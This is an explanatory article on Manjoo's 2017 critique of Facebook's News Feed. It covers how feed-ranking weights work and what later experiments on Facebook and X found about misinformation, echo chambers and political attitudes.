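# Farhad Manjoo's "Can Facebook Fix Its Own Worst Bug?" and algorithmic news feeds

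## What did Manjoo's article report and argue?

"Can Facebook Fix Its Own Worst Bug?" is a 2017 article about Facebook's part in spreading misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whether shared knowingly or not. The journalist Farhad Manjoo wrote it as a cover story for the *New York Times Magazine*, which published it in late April, less than six months after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Manjoo interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, several times for the piece. The article centres on News Feed, the personalised list of posts now called Feed. Facebook worked out what people wanted and gave them more of it, and Manjoo argued that this method may fail against falsehoods that people want.

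Manjoo had written about technology for *Slate*, the *Wall Street Journal* and other publications before becoming a technology columnist at the *New York Times* in February 2014, according to the newspaper's announcement in Roush's *NY Times tech columnist Manjoo moves to opinion section* (2018). They became an opinion columnist at the end of 2018 and left the paper in 2023. Before the 2017 article, Manjoo had explored a related idea in their first book, *True Enough: Learning to Live in a Post-Fact Society* (2008), which traced media bias to audiences more than to reporters. David Cay Johnston, reviewing the book for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, took its main point to be that the vast majority of people want the news to reinforce their beliefs.

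### Facebook before the article

News Feed started in 2006, and many users disliked it at first. According to the law review essay *Facebook's Alternative Facts*, Facebook changed it in 2012 to promote news articles, in order to compete with Twitter, and by 2014 Zuckerberg wanted it to be a "perfect personalized newspaper" for everyone in the world. Software called a feed algorithm, rather than an editor, selects the posts for each user and puts them in order. In January 2015 Facebook said it would reduce the distribution of posts that users had reported as hoaxes.

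Human editors did work on a different feature, Trending, a list of popular topics that Facebook added in 2014. An algorithm proposed the topics and the editors reviewed them. In May 2016, an election year, an unnamed former worker told the technology site Gizmodo that the team "routinely suppressed" stories of interest to conservatives, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook for an explanation. In *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), reported no evidence of systematic bias and said reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. He could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Thune Statement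 on Facebook Response to Questions* includes Facebook's concession that its guidance before July 2015 may have kept out some popular topics because major news outlets had not covered them.

So the former worker's charge was partly true. A rule that treats mainstream coverage as a test of importance will hold back stories that only conservative sites carry, even if nobody applying it has a political motive. Facebook dropped the lists of news outlets it had used for this purpose. In August 2016 it also disbanded the editorial team and made Trending more automated. Facebook said in *Search FYI* that it made the change because handwritten summaries would not scale to more topics and countries. Within days, Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Trending and News Feed were separate features, so this change explains little about what News Feed showed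 people that autumn, but it helps explain why Facebook would be slow to put people back in charge of judging news.

In November 2016 BuzzFeed News compared the 20 best-performing false election stories it could find on Facebook with the 20 best-performing election stories from 19 major news sites. From August to election day, the false stories drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments, and the real ones drew 7,367,000. The major sites had been well ahead earlier in the year. Ending the Fed, a site whose owners had registered its address only that March, produced four of the top ten false stories, including a hoax claiming that the pope had endorsed Trump. All but three of the 20 false stories were openly for Trump or against Hillary Clinton.

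The comparison covers only a handful of the most popular stories from each group. BuzzFeed News itself noted that large news sites got more engagement overall and probably had more actual readers, and a Facebook spokesman objected that top stories are a tiny fraction of the total. Still, the count shows that a new site with no reputation could match the *Washington Post*'s most popular stories in engagement.

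By then Zuckerberg had already dismissed the worry at the Techonomy conference, two days after the vote, calling the notion that fake news had affected the election at all "a pretty crazy idea" (transcribed in Poynter, 2016). He said that fake news was a very small amount of the content, that voters decide based on their lived experience, and that attributing their choice to fake news showed a lack of empathy with them. He also asked why there would be fake news on one side and not the other. BuzzFeed's list undercuts this last point, since 17 of its 20 stories leaned the same way, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed a vote.

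Two days later Zuckerberg wrote that more than 99% of what people see on Facebook is authentic and that hoaxes were "extremely unlikely" to have changed the outcome, as Fortune (2016) reported. His percentage is compatible with BuzzFeed's figure in the millions because it covers everything on Facebook, including family photographs. False stories could be a small share of the total and still a sizeable part of the political news that some people saw.

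### Scale, falsehood and the News Feed team

According to published reports of the article, Manjoo's argument starts from Facebook's size. In extracts that TheWrap printed in *Can Mark Zuckerberg Fix the ‘Dangerous Side’ of Facebook?*, Manjoo described Facebook as the largest and most influential entity in the news business, with a bigger audience than any American or European television news network or any newspaper in the Western world. Nearly two billion people used it every month. Axios' *How Facebook wrestles with dominance* (2017) reports that they also called it only a slight exaggeration to say that News Feed was the most influential source of information in history. The claim about influence is harder to accept than the one about audience, because reaching people doesn't necessarily change their minds.

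Manjoo was more careful about the election than many of Facebook's critics. Manjoo reported that Trump's victory had shaken Silicon Valley more than anything in their 17 years of covering it, and that a "nagging feeling of complicity" lay beneath the shock. But they claimed that Trump had benefited from a media environment that Facebook now shaped. That claim doesn't require believing that fake news decided the result, the idea Zuckerberg had called crazy.

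Manjoo wrote that Facebook takes in lies from cable news and Twitter and then "precisely targets each lie to the partisan bubble most receptive to it." Software that matches posts to the people likely to respond to them will do this with false posts even if it can't identify them as false, though Manjoo's phrasing suggests that it can. In another passage, highlighted by Nieman Lab, Manjoo listed groups that had used this system against Zuckerberg's hopes for a connected world, including Trump supporters, European nationalists, trolls and ISIS recruiters.

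This complaint covers much more than fake news in the sense of invented stories. Adam Mosseri, the vice president in charge of News Feed, told Manjoo that invented stories, such as the one about the pope endorsing Trump, made up a fraction of 1 percent of the posts. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer most of the complaint, because his figure excludes rumours, half-truths and slanted accounts of real events.

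Manjoo also took up the fear that Facebook shuts people into echo chambers, where they mostly meet views they already share, and cited a study in support. Facebook had done its own research on filter bubbles, in which personalisation narrows what a person sees. It had found that people tended not to click on stories opposed to their worldview even when the algorithm offered them. According to Newser's *Facebook's Big Problem* (2017), Manjoo reported that in Zuckerberg's eyes this let Facebook "off the hook". Zuckerberg had said much the same at Techonomy, where he argued that nearly everyone has some friends on the other side and that the biggest filter is users tuning out what they disagree with. "I don't know what to do about that," he added. The finding bears mostly on who is to blame rather than on what to do. If people avoid opposing views when left to choose, a service that selects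 stories based on their past choices has a problem, whoever caused it.

Manjoo traced the difficulty to how the News Feed team worked. According to Manjoo, its members did not base decisions on "fuzzy human ideas like ethics, judgment, intuition or seniority" and cared only about measurable outcomes of people's actions on the site. Manjoo described their mission as finding out what users want and supplying more of it. Zuckerberg and his chief product officer, Chris Cox, preferred to speak of what users find "meaningful". Zuckerberg had expressed the same outlook more warmly in November, when he said that you rarely go wrong if you "trust that people understand what they care about" and build systems that reflect it.

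### Zuckerberg's partial change of mind

Between the "crazy idea" remark and the article, Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Building Global Community", on 16 February 2017. It is 5,700 words long, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Warns Against Threats to Globalism* (2017). Ingram reproduced the full text in *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto* (2017). Most of it is about what Zuckerberg called social infrastructure, such as groups, safety tools and voting drives. The section on the "informed community" is the part that concerns News Feed.

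In his manifesto, Zuckerberg conceded that giving everyone a voice "may fragment our shared sense of reality". He acknowledged misinformation and outright hoaxes on Facebook, but said sensationalism and polarization worried him even more, because social media rewards simplicity and at its worst pushes people towards extremes. If people lost their common understanding, he wrote, removing all misinformation would not help much, since they would pick out different facts to suit their opinions. He also admitted mistakes in moderation, such as taking down newsworthy videos of police violence and the historic "Terror of War" photograph from Vietnam. He attributed these mistakes to scale rather than ideology, since reviewers who are right 99% of the time still make millions of errors when they handle over a hundred million items a month. He conceded nothing on filter bubbles, maintaining that social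 media already offered more diverse viewpoints than traditional media ever had.

Zuckerberg's promises followed from this diagnosis. Facebook would ban less content and instead show other perspectives beside a disputed story, with a note that fact-checkers contested it. It would aim to show a range of views, because research suggested that just showing people an article from the opposing side deepens polarization. It would treat a story as sensational if people became less likely to share it after reading it, and would in time apply such signals to whole publishers. Zuckerberg also hoped to bring one billion people into "meaningful" groups, up from 100 million. Users would set their own limits on objectionable content such as nudity and violence, and anyone who did not choose would get the setting most people in their region had chosen.

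Apart from the fact-checkers, almost all of these remedies still rely on users' input, through what they share, the settings they choose or a regional vote. Zuckerberg had changed his mind about how serious the problem was, but he still believed in relying on users to address it. In *Mark Zuckerberg Is Starting to Take Some Responsibility for Facebook's Influence* (2017), Ingram welcomed the letter as a significant evolution but found Zuckerberg "a little vague" about how the remedies would work.

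In the interviews with Manjoo, Zuckerberg sounded more open. "There's a lot more to do here than what we've done," he said, and he suggested that Facebook was only starting to realise it. He took back the November remark on 27 September 2017, five months after the article, while answering a tweet in which Trump called Facebook "always anti-Trump". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'* (2017) quoted him as writing that calling the idea crazy "was dismissive and I regret it". Jenkins (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Hits Back at President Trump’s Tweet Bashing Facebook* that he still defended Facebook's part in the election in the same post, pointing to billions of interactions about the issues and a drive that had helped some two million people register to vote.

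### Why the cure for clickbait may not work on misinformation

Facebook had some reason to trust measurement. News Feed had once been full of clickbait, headlines that win clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the story says, and Manjoo's article includes an inside account of how the company fought it. Many people clicked on such headlines, but when Facebook surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the story, as El-Arini and Tang reported in *News Feed FYI* (2014). (The survey also suggests that Manjoo went too far in saying that the team cared only about actions on the site.) Facebook then looked for better evidence of satisfaction than clicks, such as whether readers came straight back, and demoted stories that did badly on it. The political science paper *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) credits the company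 with largely solving the problem.

This worked because clickbait disappoints readers. They want the story before clicking but regret the click a few seconds later, and that regret shows up in the data. Facebook could act on the regret rather than the initial wish to click and still truthfully say it was giving people what they wanted.

A false story that flatters the reader may leave no such trace. Someone who admires Trump and comes across the false story that the pope endorsed him may read it to the end, like it and share it with friends, and might well say in a survey that it was worth seeing. All of these signals are favourable, so measuring the reader's satisfaction better would only push the story higher. This can happen even when readers care about the truth. Anyone who reads a piece of clickbait can tell that it was thin, but they can't tell that a story is a hoax unless they already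 know better or check.

Manjoo questioned whether misinformation resembles clickbait at all, in a passage that Laura Hazard Owen quoted in Nieman Lab's *It turns out people are very bad at estimating the magnitude* (2017). Manjoo wrote that Facebook's whole approach to news assumes that individual preferences ultimately coincide with the public good, and that if the two seem to differ, the company has not yet looked deeply enough into the data. Manjoo countered that decades of social science show most people prefer what feels true to their worldview even when it is false. Manjoo's *True Enough* had covered some of that research, including a 1979 study in which Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Charles Lord gave people with strong views on capital punishment substantial arguments for both sides. The mixed evidence should have moderated their views, but they ended up further apart.

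Manjoo therefore concluded that dealing with the broader problem may require something Facebook had never done, "ignoring the likes and dislikes of its users." The company would then need another basis for deciding what deserves to be seen. If it hired people to decide, it risked becoming "a media company rather than a neutral tech platform", which it had never wanted to be. The Trending dispute had given it a new reason to avoid this.

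Manjoo also wrote that mining people's preferences is likely to lead them deeper into bubbles. Research on belief cannot settle this claim by itself, because people may well favour congenial news wherever they get it, whether from a newspaper they chose or from friends. Showing that News Feed makes matters worse would require knowing which signals the algorithm uses, how much weight it gives them, and what the same people would have seen without it.

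## How does a feed algorithm decide what people see?

A feed algorithm predicts how a user will respond to each available post, combines those predictions into a score for the post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) divides the process into an inventory of posts, signals about them, predictions and a relevancy score. Facebook (2021) later explained the engineering in more detail, using an imaginary user, Juan, as an example.

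### From a thousand posts to one list

When Juan opens Facebook, the software gathers every post that his friends, his groups and the Pages he follows (public profiles, often of publishers or businesses) have shared since his last visit. For the average user, this comes to more than 1,000 posts a day. The software also includes some older posts that he never scrolled far enough to see or that his friends have since started discussing.

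Facebook runs what it calls integrity processes on every post to determine whether any restrictions should apply. A lightweight model then cuts the posts to about 500, so that the larger, slower models have fewer to score. For each remaining post, these larger models estimate how likely a user, say Juan, is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. If Juan often shares what his friend Saanvi posts, and she posted a video of her run this morning, the models will predict a high probability that he will like it.

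Facebook multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)

Here p₁ might be the probability that Juan likes the post and w₁ the weight of a like, p₂ the probability that he comments and w₂ the weight of a comment, and so on for all k actions. The score is personal even if everyone has the same weights. If Juan almost never comments, his predicted probability of commenting is close to zero for every post, so the weight of a comment hardly affects his feed.

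The software sorts the posts by score and then adjusts the order, for example to keep several videos from appearing in a row. Facebook also demotes some posts, such as clickbait, showing them lower than their predicted engagement would place them.

The order of posts depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the algorithm has to rank a friend's photo and a rumour that makes people angry.

| | Friend's photo | Angry rumour |
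|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reshare | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Probability of answering "worth your time" in a survey | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score with likes, comments and reshares all weighted 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Score with comments and reshares weighted 5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus the survey answer weighted 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

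The photo ranks above the rumour at first, falls below it once comments and reshares count for more, and moves back above it when the survey answer is included. The order changes only because the weights do, since the posts and the user's predicted behaviour stay the same. Those weights reflect somebody's judgment about what a comment or a considered opinion is worth. Facebook says it sets them using surveys that ask people which interactions they find meaningful, but it still has to choose the questions and how much the answers count.

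The formula does not account for whether a post is true. The survey answer puts the photo ahead only because the example assumes that people think less of the rumour. If they believed the rumour and found it as worthwhile as the photo, at 0.6, the rumour would score 1.11 and the photo 0.95, which illustrates Manjoo's worry about misinformation.

### How Facebook detected clickbait

A feed algorithm goes wrong when it relies on an action that is a poor sign of what people value, as clicks were for clickbait. In 2014, Facebook began comparing a link's clicks with its likes and comments, as El-Arini and Tang explained, in addition to checking whether readers came straight back. If many people opened a link but few of them liked or discussed it, it had probably disappointed them. Facebook could apply both tests without having anyone read the article.

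These signals weren't enough, so in 2015 Facebook also began measuring how long people spent reading a story in the feed, even if they didn't like it or comment, according to Fortune (2016). In early 2016 it used surveys to find posts that people enjoy but don't necessarily click, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Facebook tries to deliver more meaningful content, less clickbait*. That August, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) conceded in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that publishers were still relying on clickbait, and announced a different method.

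A team at Facebook reviewed thousands of headlines for clickbait, checking whether each one withheld information needed to understand what the article was about or misled the reader by exaggerating it. Facebook then built a system to find phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and absent from others, much as a spam filter does. Pages and websites that kept posting such headlines would appear lower in News Feed until they stopped.

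Facebook relied on human judgment as well as measurements of behaviour to beat clickbait. One of its examples of a misleading headline was "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", and to classify it someone has to know that apples are bad only for people who eat too many. Facebook's employees were making small judgments about accuracy months before the election. They could justify this because users had asked for fewer such headlines. The judgments covered only the headline. A headline stating plainly that the pope had endorsed Trump would pass both tests, because it would withhold nothing and would match the invented article beneath it.

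### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its ranking. Zuckerberg announced that his product teams would aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of "relevant content", as Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news* reported. The feed would give more prominence to posts from friends and family and less to posts from publishers and brands. Facebook had some research to support the change. Warzel's *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us* recounts that the company's data scientists had argued a month earlier that people feel worse after reading passively, while those who exchange messages and comments report less loneliness.

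A score cannot include "meaningful" until someone defines it as a number. Internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, show that Facebook did this by giving a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare, and 15 for a comment, according to CBS News. With these weights, the invented rumour scores 1.01 and the photo 0.55. Adding the survey answer at a weight of 1 no longer puts the photo ahead, since the rumour then scores 1.31 and the photo 1.15.

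Facebook's team put the first version together in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 quoted in a CNN Business story carried by KVIA. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the change wasn't a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company had drawn on significant research and tested various versions before launch.

Facebook gave comments heavy weight as signs of meaningful interaction, so people who commented on a post to object to it unknowingly caused Facebook to show them more of the same. Rewarding comments and shares also gives more influence to the people who comment and share most. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site on which a click raised an article's popularity by one point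 and a "highlight", standing in for a like or a share, added a bonus. Users with more extreme views highlighted more, so a large bonus gave them more influence over the ranking, and less extreme users ended up reading more of the articles that the more extreme users had promoted. The experiment with human participants introduced the bonus and personalised rankings together, so the evidence on their separate effects comes from simulations.

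Facebook's employees noticed something similar, warning in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. The memos are quoted in *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*, published by the News Media Alliance. The alliance represents news publishers, who lost traffic because of the change and had reason to dislike it, but the quoted warnings come from Facebook itself. According to Warzel, some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better under the new algorithm. That would be a larger effect than changing which posts people see, because it would also change the policies that parties post about.

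Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for "the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the memos' narrower claim that a ranking change spread more hostile posts. Facebook also pointed to the $13 billion it had invested in safety and complained, as Fortune (2021) reported, that reporters were drawing conclusions from a "curated selection" of millions of documents. That complaint has some merit, since people tend to write memos about things that have gone wrong.

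Much of the coverage concerned the angry emoji, which Facebook's algorithm weighted five times as heavily as a like. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook weighted reactions above likes because choosing an emoji took an extra step and so suggested a stronger feeling. One employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The Cato Institute objected that every reaction except the like carried the same weight and that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry". The objection is fair, since Facebook did not single out anger for promotion. But the weight was not necessarily harmless, because a post that drew mostly angry reactions still gained five times as much from each as it would have from a like. Facebook later cut the weight of anger to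 zero.

"Engagement-based" is a fairer description of News Feed than "engagement-optimizing", the term critics often use. Facebook ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, but used user surveys and demoted posts that won clicks to correct the ranking where it saw a problem. In early 2018 it even publicised a fall in the time people spent on the site, as Huddleston (2018) reported in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*. A company that simply maximised time would not have done this. Still, the new goal was a count of comments, reactions and reshares, which are also forms of engagement, and an undated internal Facebook document lists the measure among the company's "core growth metrics".

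### What people engage with and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. If the two were the same, ranking posts by engagement would be a reasonable way to give people what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two match on Twitter, whose algorithm also ranked posts by predicted engagement.

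In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, as in a chronological feed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users questions about every tweet. This comparison controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies of emotional posts often did not.

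The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms favour whatever brings people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

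When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Facebook believes that better measurement of what people want will solve the problem. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-sorting each user's roughly 20 tweets according to whether the user had asked for more like them. The new top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When people choose deliberately, they seem to choose less abuse of their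 own side, which is good for their mood but leaves the bubble Manjoo describes in place.

The re-sorting drew on only 20 tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study measured hostility and immediate feelings, but not accuracy or lasting attitudes. Measuring lasting attitudes requires longer experiments.

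*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests where the gap comes from on the same platform, now called X. It compared the values that 715 American users professed, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly the other way (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and a replication found a slight match for Republicans. People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies matched poorly. Replies made up under 7% of the engagement recorded, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replying to argue with a post may therefore lead the algorithm to show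 a user more posts they disagree with, although Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested that mechanism directly. Facebook's system, which gave a comment 15 points, would have carried the same risk.

### How Meta ranks posts now

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, describes two ranking systems for the feed. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the people, Pages and groups a user has chosen. The steps are nearly the same as in 2021, including the cut to about 500 posts. The system predicts, among other things, how likely the user is to scroll past a post and how long they will stay on an outside website after clicking a link. The second prediction resembles the 2014 clickbait test.

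In an undated explanation, Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models. It tends to rely most on predictions of clicks, reactions, shares and viewing time, and less on predictions of whether a user would find a post "worth your time" or a news article informative. A predicted angry reaction, which once counted for five points and later for none, now counts against a post. If a fact-checker has rated a post false, the system also uses that rating, which is separate from its predictions of what users will do.

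The second system recommends posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, also updated in June 2026, the system draws on a portion of Facebook's public content and predicts, among other things, how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or dismiss it. Meta's list of predictions includes how likely the user is to click "Show more", but not how they would answer a survey.

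Recommendations weaken Zuckerberg's 2016 defence that people's friends and their own choices do most of the filtering. A user may see a recommended post without having chosen its author or anyone who shared it. Users can still click "Following" for a chronological feed without recommendations, but this takes them out of the main feed.

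## Have experiments borne out the article's claims?

Researchers have since tested three of the article's claims: that News Feed spread misinformation widely, shut people into echo chambers, and changed politics. False stories reached a large audience on Facebook, but they were a small part of what most people saw. Users see much more from people who share their politics than from opponents, although only about a fifth get more than three quarters of their posts from their own side. Changing Facebook's feed for three months had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Experiments on X have found effects, but most were small.

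### The evidence in 2017

About seven weeks before Manjoo's article, Benkler, Faris and colleagues (2017) published *Breitbart-led right-wing media ecosystem altered broader media agenda* in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They analysed 1.25 million election stories and looked at which sites the same people shared. Clinton's supporters mostly followed traditional news outlets, while Trump's gave most of their attention to newer partisan sites centred on Breitbart. The researchers argued that if technology were the main cause of polarization, the left and the right would look alike. The pattern was also similar on Facebook and Twitter, so they attributed it to human choices and political campaigning rather than one company's algorithm.

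This is a good argument against giving News Feed all the blame, but it doesn't rule out a partial role. An algorithm that responds to what people already like could widen a difference that began elsewhere, and Twitter also introduced a feed algorithm in 2016. The platforms differed too. Ending the Fed, which produced several of the hoaxes on BuzzFeed's list, was one of the three most-shared right-wing sites on Facebook in the month before the election but was not prominent on Twitter. Benkler and colleagues also thought "fake news" was the wrong name for much of the problem, because many popular stories arranged true or partly true facts into a misleading message. That supports Manjoo's decision to look beyond invented stories.

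The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated in 2017 that people had shared false stories favouring Trump 30 million times on Facebook, and false stories favouring Clinton 8 million times. But they thought the average American adult had seen only one or perhaps several such stories.

The research that Zuckerberg believed cleared Facebook appears to be *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a 2015 paper by three Facebook employees, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. They studied the news links that 10.1 million American users could have seen, did see and clicked on. If users had got their news from random people on Facebook, about 45% of what liberals saw and 40% of what conservatives saw would have come from the other side. Among the links their friends shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Facebook's ranking then made liberals 8% less likely, and conservatives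 5% less likely, to see opposing stories than agreeable ones. When opposing stories did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on them than on agreeable ones, and conservatives 17%.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The effects of ranking and clicking are also hard to separate, since the algorithm used people's past clicks to rank posts. The sample is another weakness because it included only people who stated their politics on their profiles. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) later described this group as a "small minority" of users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

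### How much misinformation people see

Nyhan and colleagues had better data. Their paper came from a collaboration between academics and Meta researchers during the 2020 election. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block their results. Participants whose feeds were left unchanged saw an average of 267 posts a day, of which about two (0.76%) came from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation. The share of false posts could be higher or lower, since such sources also publish true stories and other people post false ones. But the figure makes Mosseri's "fraction of 1 percent" for invented stories believable. On a service with 231 million monthly users in the United States, that is still a great many views.

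Those views are spread unevenly, so an average across all users understates what some of them see. Another paper from the collaboration found that 97% of the political news links that fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative viewers than liberal ones, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) gives a further reason why Facebook's cure for clickbait may not work on misinformation. In over 35 million public Facebook posts, around 75% of forwarded links were shared by people who had not clicked on them first. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme stories and for stories that matched the user's own politics. The cure relies on readers coming straight back from a story that disappoints them, and people who never open the story can't provide that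 signal.

### How common echo chambers are

Nyhan and colleagues found that in the summer of 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Like-minded sources supplied more than three quarters of the posts for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%.

Manjoo was right that Facebook users mostly hear from their own side, but few are completely isolated. Most of what they see isn't about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, got a higher figure, 18%, by collecting posts from the public Pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. They could not see how Facebook ranked those posts, and their figure excludes posts from friends,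 which may explain much of the difference.

None of these figures measures how much the algorithm contributes, because people also choose like-minded friends. Researchers disagree about this even when they look at the same data. According to one of the 2020 papers, News Feed's ranking increases the separation between liberals and conservatives. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, objected that the paper's evidence shows no such increase overall.

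### Changing Facebook's feed

The best way to find out what an algorithm does is to change it for a randomly chosen group of people. The collaboration did this in three experiments, each lasting three months around the 2020 election.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and saw fewer uncivil posts, but they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. This is some evidence against the view that engagement-based ranking is what spreads misinformation. A likely explanation is that Facebook's algorithm also demotes some untrustworthy sources, while a chronological feed does not.

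*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, when researchers removed all reshared posts. This fits the warnings about reshares in Facebook's internal memos. People also ended up knowing less about the news.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber directly by ranking content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 users. This cut the share of such content from 53.7% to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from politically mixed sources made up the rest of the difference. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

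None of the three changes detectably altered people's political opinions or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight main measures, including belief in false claims.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, overstated the findings when he said they added to research showing "little evidence" that social media causes harmful polarization. The experiments tested three changes to a feed during a bitter election, mostly on people who had used Facebook for years. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) says more accurately that the results expose the limits of changing news feeds as a way to reduce polarization. Nyhan and colleagues cautioned that they could not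 measure the effects of earlier use, and that adding like-minded posts might increase polarization more than removing them reduces it.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Facebook was not running its normal algorithm for part of the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to News Feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who had not reported these changes, were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that let through less misinformation than usual, at least for part of the study.

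Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the share under the normal algorithm would still have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not match exactly, but it suggests that the criticism weakens the finding without reversing it.

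Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a press report in which Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. Meta and its academic partners also said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science* decided that the paper did not need a correction.

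That reply answers the suspicion of interference, but outside researchers still don't know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Manjoo suggested that Facebook might have to overrule its users' preferences. For a few months the company did something close to that, and the share of untrustworthy news seems to have dropped.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All three Facebook experiments took something away from people who were used to the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also test the effect of introducing the algorithm, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the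 other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

Switching the algorithm on made these people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points). Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

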